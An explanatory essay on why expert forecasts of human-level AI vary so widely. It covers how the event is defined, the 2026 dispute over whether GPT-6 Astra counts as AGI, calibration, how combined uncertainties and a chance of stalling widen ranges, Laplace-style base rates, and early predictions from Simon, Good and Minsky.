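# Forecasting when machines will match humans: why expert estimates are so wide, and how intuition compares with structured methods

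## What is being forecast and how a forecast of a date can be judged

In AI research, a timeline is a forecast of when machines will reach a given level of ability, usually the ability to do whatever human workers do. AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters all publish timelines, and their dates differ widely. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters and noted that answers to one large survey of researchers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years ahead. It judged none of the forecasts especially reliable. Some rest on an overall impression of how the field is going, while others use a stated procedure, such as averaging many people's answers or calculating from a model. People dispute how much the procedure helps.

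Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, gave an impression of this kind in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalled that he had long thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 followed, and he had also been working for two years on the deliberate reasoning that such systems lacked. He wrote, "I now see it as 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence."

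Taken literally, that gives a 90% chance that the event falls between 2028 and 2043. Bengio did not divide the remaining 10% between earlier and later dates, name a most likely year, or describe a calculation. Two months earlier he had given a 95% interval for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and the compilation *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* lists the same endpoints, 5 and 20 years. He may have regarded the two targets as nearly the same, since he accepted the argument that human-level systems would become superhuman almost automatically. But a 95% interval allows half the chance of error that a 90% interval does, so it should have been wider, and it was not. The numbers look more like a way of expressing "soon, but I am unsure" than like figures taken from a worked-out distribution.

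### Which event

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster has defined the event. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked researchers to forecast two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For HLMI, respondents had to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, such as being able to serve on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. They also had to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their HLMI dates are conditional on that. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though the two sound almost alike.

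Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Information Age, describes it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but OpenAI has also used "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds puzzle-like tests for AI, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine could meet either the charter's definition or the foundation's without meeting the other. For example, it could do most office work but still learn an unfamiliar game slowly.

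In September 2026 these differences led to a public dispute over whether the event had already happened. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company did not officially call the model AGI, as Android Authority noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived.

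Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to announce AGI; OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang had already announced AGI once, in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman had then proposed a test of whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to be worth $1 billion. Few AI researchers accept that test, according to Fortune (2026).

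People can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a machine has reached AGI. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from the ARC Prize foundation, gives the model's scores on unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% with memory features that OpenAI had designed for it. With those features, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The foundation still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed-ended and the real world is not. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doubted that the question had an answer, because AGI has no stable definition to measure against. Sam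 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as a "very poorly defined" term while allowing that it was "sort of" here.

Before Astra, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims that AGI has arrived confuse benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests and concluded that no generally accepted empirical test exists and that neither Brockman nor Huang had named one. The scores it collected from OpenAI are uneven, with 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

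HLMI is a stricter standard and, partly for that reason, easier to apply. It requires machines to do every task, and at a lower cost than people. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per attempted game, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. As far as those figures allow a comparison, Astra played more efficiently than people but cost much more.

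If Brockman is right, human-level AI arrived about three years after Bengio's essay, before his 90% range began in 2028, but if Walsh is right, the range could still prove correct. By February 2026, Bengio himself was saying that the idea of AGI reaching human level had become "meaningless", since systems will be extremely stupid and weak in some ways and also dangerous if the wrong people get hold of them (quoted in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'*, 2026).

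### A date as a spread of probability

Once the event is defined, the fullest forecast of its date is a curve that shows, for each year, the cumulative probability, or the chance that the event will have happened by then. The curve starts near zero and never falls. The median year is where it crosses 50%, and an 80% range runs from the year where it crosses 10% to the year where it crosses 90%. If the forecaster thinks the event might never happen, the curve levels off below 100%.

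For example, the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks, asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. This avoided the need to define AGI by leaving the judgment to him. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in scored tournaments, gave this a 1.0% chance of happening by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Treated as a single cumulative distribution, these answers imply about a 20% chance that he first does so between 2030 and 2050, 54% between 2050 and 2100, and 25% later or never.

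The same group, asked separately for the date of "advanced AI", gave a median year of 2060 and a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The range extends 25 years before the median and 60 years after it. This asymmetry is normal, because an event that has not yet happened cannot come before today but has no latest possible date.

Many public forecasts give only one point on the curve. Analytics India Magazine reported that Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, gave a probability of 0.5 that AI would become smarter than people within 20 years. This gives the median of his distribution but not its width. Someone nearly sure that the date is between 18 and 22 years away could give the same forecast as someone who would not be surprised by three years or two hundred.

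Expert forecasts can span a wide range of dates because each person is uncertain, which spreads out their own probability curve, and because different people's curves are far apart. Readers often confuse the two. In a 2023 discussion of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did), Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil had medians of 2027, 2036 and 2073, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*. The 46-year gap between the earliest and latest medians doesn't measure how sure each of them was.

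A small calculation shows how the two combine. Treat the three medians as the centres of three curves, and suppose that each curve has a standard deviation of nine years, the figure that the forecasting group Samotsvety attached to its own median of 2041. If somebody averages the curves with equal weight, the variance of the result is the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance of their centres:

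81 + 396 = 477, which is a standard deviation of about 22 years.

Disagreement accounts for more than four fifths of that variance. But three people who all centred their forecasts on 2045, each with a standard deviation of 22 years, would produce an equally wide average without disagreeing at all. A reader who sees only the pooled curve can't tell which case produced it. The difference matters because people who disagree can debate their reasons, while if they already agree, only new evidence could narrow the forecast.

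### From impression to model

Forecasts range from bare impressions to the results of structured methods. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, gave an example of a bare impression in an October 2026 interview, when he said that AGI could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said five to ten. The December range begins at the end of 2030 and the October range ends in 2029, so they do not overlap. Neither, as reported, came with a probability, and Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention.

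The next step is to make people state probabilities. AI Impacts asked half of its HLMI respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person supplied three points, and the survey team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them. Respondents may still be relying on impressions, but they have stated how uncertain they are. The third step is to pool the forecasts, which the team did by averaging the curves. The forecasting website Metaculus also pools forecasts, and its AGI question has nearly 2,000 responses.

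A forecaster can also start from a base rate, which is how often comparable things have happened. The foundation Open Philanthropy published an analysis that treats each past year, researcher-year or increase in computing power as a trial that could have produced AGI but did not. Its central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, though other plausible settings gave between 1% and 18%. According to the analysis, choosing the comparison "requires highly subjective judgments".

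Explicit models are the most structured way to forecast. Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody will be able to afford it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes an exercise that fed some of the superforecasters' own predictions into this model but kept Cotra's estimate of the computation required. The result was a probability of roughly 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. Compared with the superforecasters' direct answers to the question about Bostrom, the 2030 figure is three times as high, the 2050 figure is almost the same, and the 2100 figure is about 14 points lower. The two forecasts have different targets, so this is not a clean experiment, but it does show that the procedure can change the probabilities even when many of the underlying opinions stay the same. A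 model also depends on its author's judgement, in this case Cotra's estimate of the computation required.

None of these steps measures expertise. Bengio guessed despite being a leading expert, and a layman can work out a base rate with a spreadsheet. 80,000 Hours adds that a researcher can publish papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. According to its review, company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems but also an incentive to hype them. Superforecasters have proven judgement about near-term events, but they know less about AI and have no demonstrated record on questions this distant. Comparing an expert's hunch with superforecasters' pooled estimate therefore changes at least two things, the forecaster and the method, and either could account for a difference in the results.

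### Calibration, sharpness and the single event

Forecasters are calibrated when their probabilities match how often things happen. If a person gives 80% ranges for ten quantities, about eight of the ranges should contain the true value. If only five do, the ranges were probably too narrow. Experiments have found this fault, called overprecision, in many fields. The count also depends on chance. When the ten questions are independent, a perfectly calibrated person gets exactly eight only 30% of the time, and six or fewer 12% of the time. Questions about AI are rarely independent, because a single surge in progress can push the true values outside all ten ranges.

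A well-calibrated forecast can still be too wide to be useful. Suppose someone gives the same 80% range, from 5 to 150 years, for every future technology, because four fifths of past technologies took that long. The range may well contain the true date about eight times in ten, but it wouldn't help a government decide what to do this decade. Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029 is narrow enough to help, but it may be wrong.

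The Brier score, a standard measure for yes-or-no forecasts, takes account of both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. To score a forecast of a date, one picks a deadline. On Bostrom affirming AGI by 2030, the XPT superforecasters said 1% and the tournament's five AI specialists said 9%. If he has not done so by then, the scores will be

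(0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001 and (0.09 − 0)² = 0.0081,

and both groups will look superb. If he has, they will be 0.98 and 0.83, and both will look terrible. An early deadline therefore allows an early score, but it tests only the bottom of the curve, where these two groups barely differ on this scale. Their real disagreement is over 2050, when the specialists' figure is 46% and the superforecasters' 20.5%.

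Human-level AI will arrive at most once, and one event is weak evidence about calibration. Suppose a forecast is equally likely to come from a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time or from one whose ranges contain it only half the time. A hit raises the chance that it came from the calibrated forecaster to 62%, and a miss lowers it to 29%. In *AI #194*, the newsletter writer thezvi warns particularly against reading too much into a miss, because half of all events come later than the median of a well-calibrated forecast. The Astra quarrel also suggests that people may not agree on whether the forecast hit or missed. Anyone deciding now which timelines to trust has to use other evidence: how the ranges were produced, how earlier guesses turned out, and how the same people and methods perform on questions that already have answers.

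## Why uncertainty about a few quantities gives a range of decades

A forecaster can be fairly sure about each quantity in a timeline and still end up with a range of decades. Moderate uncertainties multiply, and a modest chance that today's methods will fail makes the late end of the range much later. The numbers in the calculations for distance, speed and stalling are invented to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and are not estimates of when HLMI will arrive.

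### Distance and speed

Suppose that capability grows by doubling, on some scale such as the length of task that an AI system can complete. The waiting time is then

remaining doublings × time per doubling.

A forecaster is 80% confident that 3 to 10 doublings remain, and 80% confident that each will take 4 to 12 months. She treats the two quantities as independent, so learning the number of doublings would not change her estimate of how long each takes. She gives both a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. She therefore thinks each quantity is as likely to be more than twice her median as less than half of it.

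The median of such a curve is the square root of the product of the two ends. That gives √(3 × 10), or 5.5 doublings, and √(4 × 12), or 6.9 months per doubling. Multiplying these gives her median wait, about 38 months or 3.2 years.

It is tempting to get the range by multiplying the two low ends (12 months) and the two high ends (120 months). But the wait reaches those extremes only if she is badly wrong about both quantities in the same direction, and the span from 1 to 10 years actually has a 93% chance of containing the date. The correct method works with logarithms. From the median to either end, the distance range covers 0.602 on the natural-log scale and the speed range covers 0.549. Independent errors combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

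√(0.602² + 0.549²) = 0.815, and e^0.815 = 2.26.

Dividing and multiplying the median by 2.26 gives an 80% range of 1.4 to 7.1 years. The top of that range is about five times the bottom, although neither input varied by much more than a factor of three. The range is wider because errors in the two inputs multiply. If 50% more doublings remain and each takes 50% longer, the wait is 2.25 times as long. If the two quantities were added instead, the same errors would make the total only 1.5 times as long.

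The late side is longer for the same reason. A 2.26-fold error that shortens the wait moves the median 1.8 years earlier, while one that lengthens the wait moves it 4 years later.

This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent, but a single hard problem could both add to the remaining work and slow progress on it. If the two errors always went together, the 80% range really would be 1 to 10 years.

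### A chance that present methods stall

All of this assumes that progress continues by the same kind of doubling until the goal is reached. Oxford researcher Toby Ord lists 14 common mistakes about timelines in the August 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. One is to assume that AI research is just hill-climbing, meaning steady improvement on what already exists.

Suppose that the forecaster gives a 30% chance to a stall, in which present methods stop short and further progress requires a new idea. In that case her median wait is 30 years, with an 80% range of 10 to 90. Her overall chance that the event has happened by a given year is

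0.7 × (chance if methods keep working) + 0.3 × (chance if they stall).

The early end of her new range is 1.6 years, when the first curve has reached 14% and the stall curve is still close to zero. The median is 4.5 years, when the curves are at 71% and about 1%. The late end is about 43 years, when the stall curve reaches two thirds. The first curve has contributed practically all of its 70 points by year 20, so the stall curve has to supply 20 of its 30 points to bring the total to 90%.

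Her 80% range therefore goes from 1.4–7.1 years to 1.6–43 years, while her median moves by little more than a year. The late end is very sensitive to the probability of a stall:

| Chance of a stall (invented) | Median wait | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 years | 1.4 to 7.1 years |
| 10% | 3.5 years | 1.5 to 12 years |
| 20% | 3.9 years | 1.5 to 30 years |
| 30% | 4.5 years | 1.6 to 43 years |

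Nobody can measure the chance of a stall well, and even a small disagreement about it has a large effect on the late end of a forecast. If one person puts the chance at 10% and another at 20%, and they agree about everything else, their medians will be five months apart but the late ends of their ranges will be 18 years apart.

Published forecasts have a similar shape. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should hold wide ranges. The essay reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's curve for when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own curve, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, had a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to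 100 years. He objects to summarizing a curve like Kokotajlo's as "4 years", because almost everyone would take that to mean between three and five.

When a forecast mixes scenarios, the predicted remaining wait can also grow as time passes without the event. After ten such years, the forecaster should raise her probability that methods have stalled from 30% to 92%, because the event would very likely have happened by then under the other scenario. Her median remaining wait grows from 4.5 years to about 21, even if she keeps the same assumptions and learns nothing else in those ten years.

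### Seventy years without success

A forecaster at the opposite extreme knows only that people have been trying since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, usually taken as the start of the field, and have not succeeded after 70 years. He knows nothing about distance, speed or methods.

Laplace developed his rule of succession in the early nineteenth century for this kind of ignorance. It assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After N failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + 2). After 70 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is therefore 1/72. The chance of another failure is 71/72, and if that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is 72/73. Multiplying these fractions gives a 71/(71 + x) chance of x more years of failure,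 because each numerator cancels the denominator before it.

The extra 1 depends on counting in years, which is an arbitrary choice. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show the problem with a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Someone who counts the decade as one trial gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade, while someone who counts ten yearly trials gives 11/21. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. In general, after t years without the event,

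P(wait longer than x) = t/(t + x).

The formula also follows in continuous time if the event has a constant but unknown rate k, with all values of k equally likely at the start. For a given k, the chance of no event in t years is e^(−kt), so after t years without the event, each value of k has weight e^(−kt). The chance of no event in the next x years is e^(−kx). The weighted average of this chance is the integral of e^(−k(t + x)) over all k, which is 1/(t + x), divided by the integral of e^(−kt), which is 1/t. The probability of x more years without the event is therefore t/(t + x).

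With t = 70, the chance of a longer wait is 90% at 7.8 years, 50% at 70 years and 10% at 630 years. Counted from 2026, the median year is 2096 and the 80% range runs from 2034 to 2656. The average wait is infinite, as Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* for curves of this form. Each possible rate is constant, but the longer the event fails to happen, the more the evidence favours low rates, so the expected wait keeps growing. Ord stresses that the change is in the observer and that the thing observed may not have changed.

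### Objections to the formula

Laplace's rule was far too optimistic at the start. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the Open Philanthropy analysis that put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, Davidson calculates that the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of effort and a 91% chance within ten years. Later failures have not removed all of that optimism, and applying the rule at the end of 2020 gives a 20% chance by 2036. In *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a discussion of the analysis, Davidson says that even his best examples of quick and dramatic technical progress took more than 50 years on average, and his list left out the many projects that failed.

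Davidson fixes this by choosing a lower chance for the first year, based on how long other ambitious technologies took, with 1 in 300 as his central choice. After 70 years of failure, the yearly chance is 1 in 370, which makes the median wait about 370 years and the 80% range roughly 41 to 3,300 years. This removes the absurd starting point, but the answer now depends mostly on the initial 1 in 300, which the 70 years of failure have hardly changed.

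The other main objection is that the yearly chance can't have been constant, since effort and knowledge have both grown. Ord's paper covers the case where the chance grows over time while its overall scale remains unknown. Applying his approach to 70 failed years gives very different forecasts:

| How the yearly chance has changed | Median wait | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70 years | 8 to 630 years |
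| In proportion to the time since 1956 | 29 years | 4 to 151 years |
| By 11% every year | 7 years | 1 to 22 years |

The 11% is the growth rate that Davidson assumed for the number of AI researchers up to 2036, and extending it back to 1956 is only illustrative. At that growth rate the enormous tail disappears, because more than half of all the work ever done on the problem would have taken place in the last seven years, so the earlier decades of failure barely affect the forecast.

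But the last row also relies on the strong assumption that every researcher-year has the same chance of success. If nobody knows whether AGI takes a million researcher-years or a billion, one more year of work by one person may matter less as the total grows. Davidson therefore treats each *percentage* increase in total effort as a trial. Under steady 11% growth, every year then contains about the same number of trials, and the median forecast returns to 70 years. To overturn the formula, a critic has to say how much a given amount of effort raises the chance of success, as well as pointing out that effort has grown. Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researcher-years and 15% counting computing power. The last two are higher because he expected researchers and computing power to increase unusually fast after 2020.

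A more damaging objection is that knowledge grows. The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same t/(t + x) formula in 1993 as a general rule for predicting how long things will last. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that both of the usual derivations are flawed and that the rule is justified only when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale. Caves illustrated this with six dogs, all more than ten years old. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age, and Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would not. Gott declined, and would have lost all six bets. People know roughly how long dogs live, and ignoring that makes the forecast worse.

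AI forecasters have nothing as good as a table of dogs' lifespans, but they know more than the number 70, because they can see what current systems do and how quickly those systems are improving. Davidson acknowledges that his framework excludes such evidence and that some people consider it the most important available. The 630-year figure is best read as the result of deliberately leaving it out.

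### Personal uncertainty and disagreement

The average of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's curves was wide because each forecaster was uncertain and because they disagreed. A two-person example, also with invented numbers, shows why the variances from these two sources add. Suppose Ana's curve has a mean of 10 years from now and a standard deviation of 6 years, and Ben's has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 12. Wallis (2005), in *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts*, proposes treating the combined forecast as a mixture, which means picking one forecaster at random and then drawing a date from that person's curve.

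A date drawn this way can miss the group's mean of 20 years for two reasons. It can fall away from the chosen person's own mean, and that person's mean is itself 10 years from 20. The squares of the two misses add, because the cross terms average out to zero. With personal uncertainty first and disagreement second, the total variance is

(36 + 144)/2 + 10² = 90 + 100 = 190.

The combined standard deviation is 13.8 years. If Ana and Ben agreed on a mean of 20 years but each remained as uncertain as before, it would fall to 9.5 years. If they kept their different means and each became certain of their own, it would still be 10 years.

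Economists use this split on surveys in which forecasters give probabilities for different levels of inflation. Vansteenberghe (2024, *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*) traces it to Zarnowitz and Lambros in 1987. The t/(t + x) curve has infinite variance, so the split doesn't work on it directly, but one can split the variance of the logarithm of the waiting time instead.

Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, find that if individual forecasters state the right amount of uncertainty on average, adding their disagreement makes the combined forecast too wide. They suggest leaving the disagreement out.

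Ana and Ben can't both meet that condition, though. Their means are 20 years apart, so the squares of their two misses average at least 100 whatever the true date is, but the variances they stated average only 90. If they kept forecasting like this over many questions, at least one of them would have to be overprecise. Disagreement that large suggests that the individual ranges are too narrow, and if they are, adding the disagreement to the combined range partly corrects for this. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a narrow range requires giving very little chance to the possibility that equally well-informed people see things more clearly.

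### What would narrow the range

Better measurement of progress would only partly narrow the range. With no chance of a stall, learning the exact time per doubling would narrow the first forecaster's range from 1.4–7.1 years to 1.7–5.8 years, and learning the exact distance instead would narrow it to 1.8–5.5 years. With a 30% chance of a stall, learning both exactly would leave the late end at 43 years, because the part of the range beyond the first decade or two comes entirely from the possible stall.

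To lower the late end of her range, she needs evidence about whether present methods can match humans, for example whether a weakness that has persisted through several generations of systems starts to shrink. If she could rule out a stall, the late end would fall to 7.1 years. If the evidence confirmed a stall, her range would widen to 10 to 90 years, almost twice its previous width.

People may not have a clear idea of how much progress remains until machines are close to matching humans. *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen on forecasting when that point will come, which they compare to a plane starting to taxi to the runway. They argue for using a Pareto distribution, a family of long-tailed curves closely related to t/(t + x).

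Forecasters can reduce their disagreement without new evidence. If Ana means a machine that does office work and Ben means HLMI, a shared definition would remove part of the gap between their estimates. Any gap that remains after they have debated their reasons comes from how they weigh the same facts, and probably only events will settle that. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, though. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) compared disagreement within a panel of AI advisers with the size of the panel's errors in forecasting price changes. The average error rose from about 10 percentage points where the advisers agreed most to 21 where they agreed least, but the error from simply predicting no change rose by almost the same amount. Disagreement was mostly a sign that prices would move a lot, and agreement did not show that the panel was forecasting more skilfully.

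The width of a range in years also depends on how far off the forecaster expects the event to be. Ranges of 1 to 9 years and 10 to 90 years are equally precise in proportion, since both span a factor of nine, but the second is ten times as wide. Comparing widths in years would therefore make Ben look less careful than Ana simply because he expects a later date. Vansteenberghe finds a related effect in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, where about 70% of the variation in average stated uncertainty about inflation is associated with how far the consensus forecast is from the 2% target.

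A wide range is a fault when the forecaster had evidence that would have justified a narrower one. The man who answers 8 to 630 years is ignoring what he can see today's systems do. The woman who answers 1.6 to 43 years has used her evidence. She could narrow her range to 1.4 to 7.1 years by ignoring the possibility that present methods might stall, but her evidence doesn't justify that.

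## The record of individual guesses since the 1950s

The founders of AI began publishing dates within two years of the Dartmouth conference. They usually gave a number of years without a probability, and their best-known dates passed long ago without human-level AI. Only a few people made those predictions, and many of their colleagues expected a much longer wait, though people often cite the misses as a reason to distrust anyone who names a date today.

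### Simon, Good, Minsky and Moravec

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, presenting work he had done with Allen Newell. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that Simon also expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs by then, "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". That wording is loose enough that many theories would meet it on a generous reading.

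A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the prediction. That computer could only play chess. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), which traced many early predictions to their original texts, quotes a history of the field on why chess mattered so much to the first researchers. They believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect.

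Simon gave no date for his broadest claim, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. A blogger who reread Simon's lecture about 60 years later thought the world was still some distance from that future (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this prediction, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as those in rough, irregular surroundings. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, also treats comparative advantage as the basis of Simon's essay. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines'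 lead is smaller there than in other jobs. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment, but his technical claim is still almost as bold as it sounds. He was not quite predicting HLMI, because he didn't say that machines would be cheaper than people. Even without that condition, no machine could do all human work in 1980.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, gave ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. The guess applied only if somebody built the machine within 100 years, which he considered "odds on", or more likely than not. He may therefore have thought there was a substantial chance of no such machine before 2059, so quoting only the 20 years makes him sound much surer than he was.

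In 1962 Good predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) claimed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and thought it more probable than not that it would arrive in the twentieth century. By 1970 he had moved his date to about 1994, give or take ten years, although he had also changed what he was forecasting.

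In 1961 Marvin Minsky, then 33, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, but because he said "may", no outcome could have proved him wrong. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction failed in the 1990s.

Minsky may never have made his most famous prediction. In *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. According to Muehlhauser, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Another researcher in the article also complained of imaginary quotations. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot in his article and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky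 recalled that he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who thought that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so is from 1981, after the disputed deadline had passed.

From the collection he studied, Muehlhauser mentions only three forecasts of HLMI or something like it published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extended the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. This method predicts when the hardware will be ready, but the intelligence will arrive then only if no new ideas are necessary. The small number of forecasts counts against the joke that AI researchers have promised success in 20 years every year since Dartmouth. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early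 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems, and that few people then expected general machine intelligence soon.

### Colleagues who expected a long wait

Some prominent scientists doubted the optimists. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth conference, wrote in 1963 that machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future". At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Labs that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false", and Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM computer would eventually do. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Neither Shannon nor Pierce named a year here, so a list of dated forecasts would omit them but include the optimists.

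Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. They were asked how long it would be before a computing system had adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, warned that there was no objective basis for such predictions and that he could only record subjective opinion.

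In *Michie and overoptimism*, Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts counted 63 survey answers to the question of when machines would reach adult human level. She compared them with a collection of public predictions that included only eleven others from before 1980. The median survey answer was 50 years, a longer wait than in almost all later surveys. If machines had not reached adult human level by 2022, nearly three fifths of the respondents were too optimistic. But the most common answer, more than 50 years, has not been wrong so far.

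People who expect success soon have more reason to publish a date, which can badly distort the record. Suppose that 27 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within 20 years, as in Michie's poll, and that 30% of them publish a date, compared with 5% of the others. (The publishing rates are invented.) About eight researchers would then publish a date within 20 years, and about four would publish a later one. More than two thirds of the published dates would fall within 20 years, although nearly three quarters of the researchers expect a longer wait.

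AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about how the poll was done and may not have run it himself. The respondents had also seen 16 years of slow progress since Dartmouth, so their answers don't show what the field believed in 1957. Some may have had reasons to sound cautious, too. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study, examines a meeting that Michie and nine others held in Italy in June 1972. It argues that participants were disingenuous when they claimed it was too early to speculate about social effects, partly because they feared for their funding. The argument doesn't cover dates, but the same fear could have lengthened some of the forecasts in the poll.

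### Ninety-five predictions

The first systematic attempt to count such guesses came 40 years after Michie's poll. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers had assembled for the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the stated year if the forecaster had given it a 50% chance. If the source was a group, he took the median expert's answer, so a poll of dozens of people became a single entry. This made the predictions easy to compare but removed their uncertainty. Good's range of 1984 to 2004 becomes 1994, and McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" becomes 2229 by the same rule.

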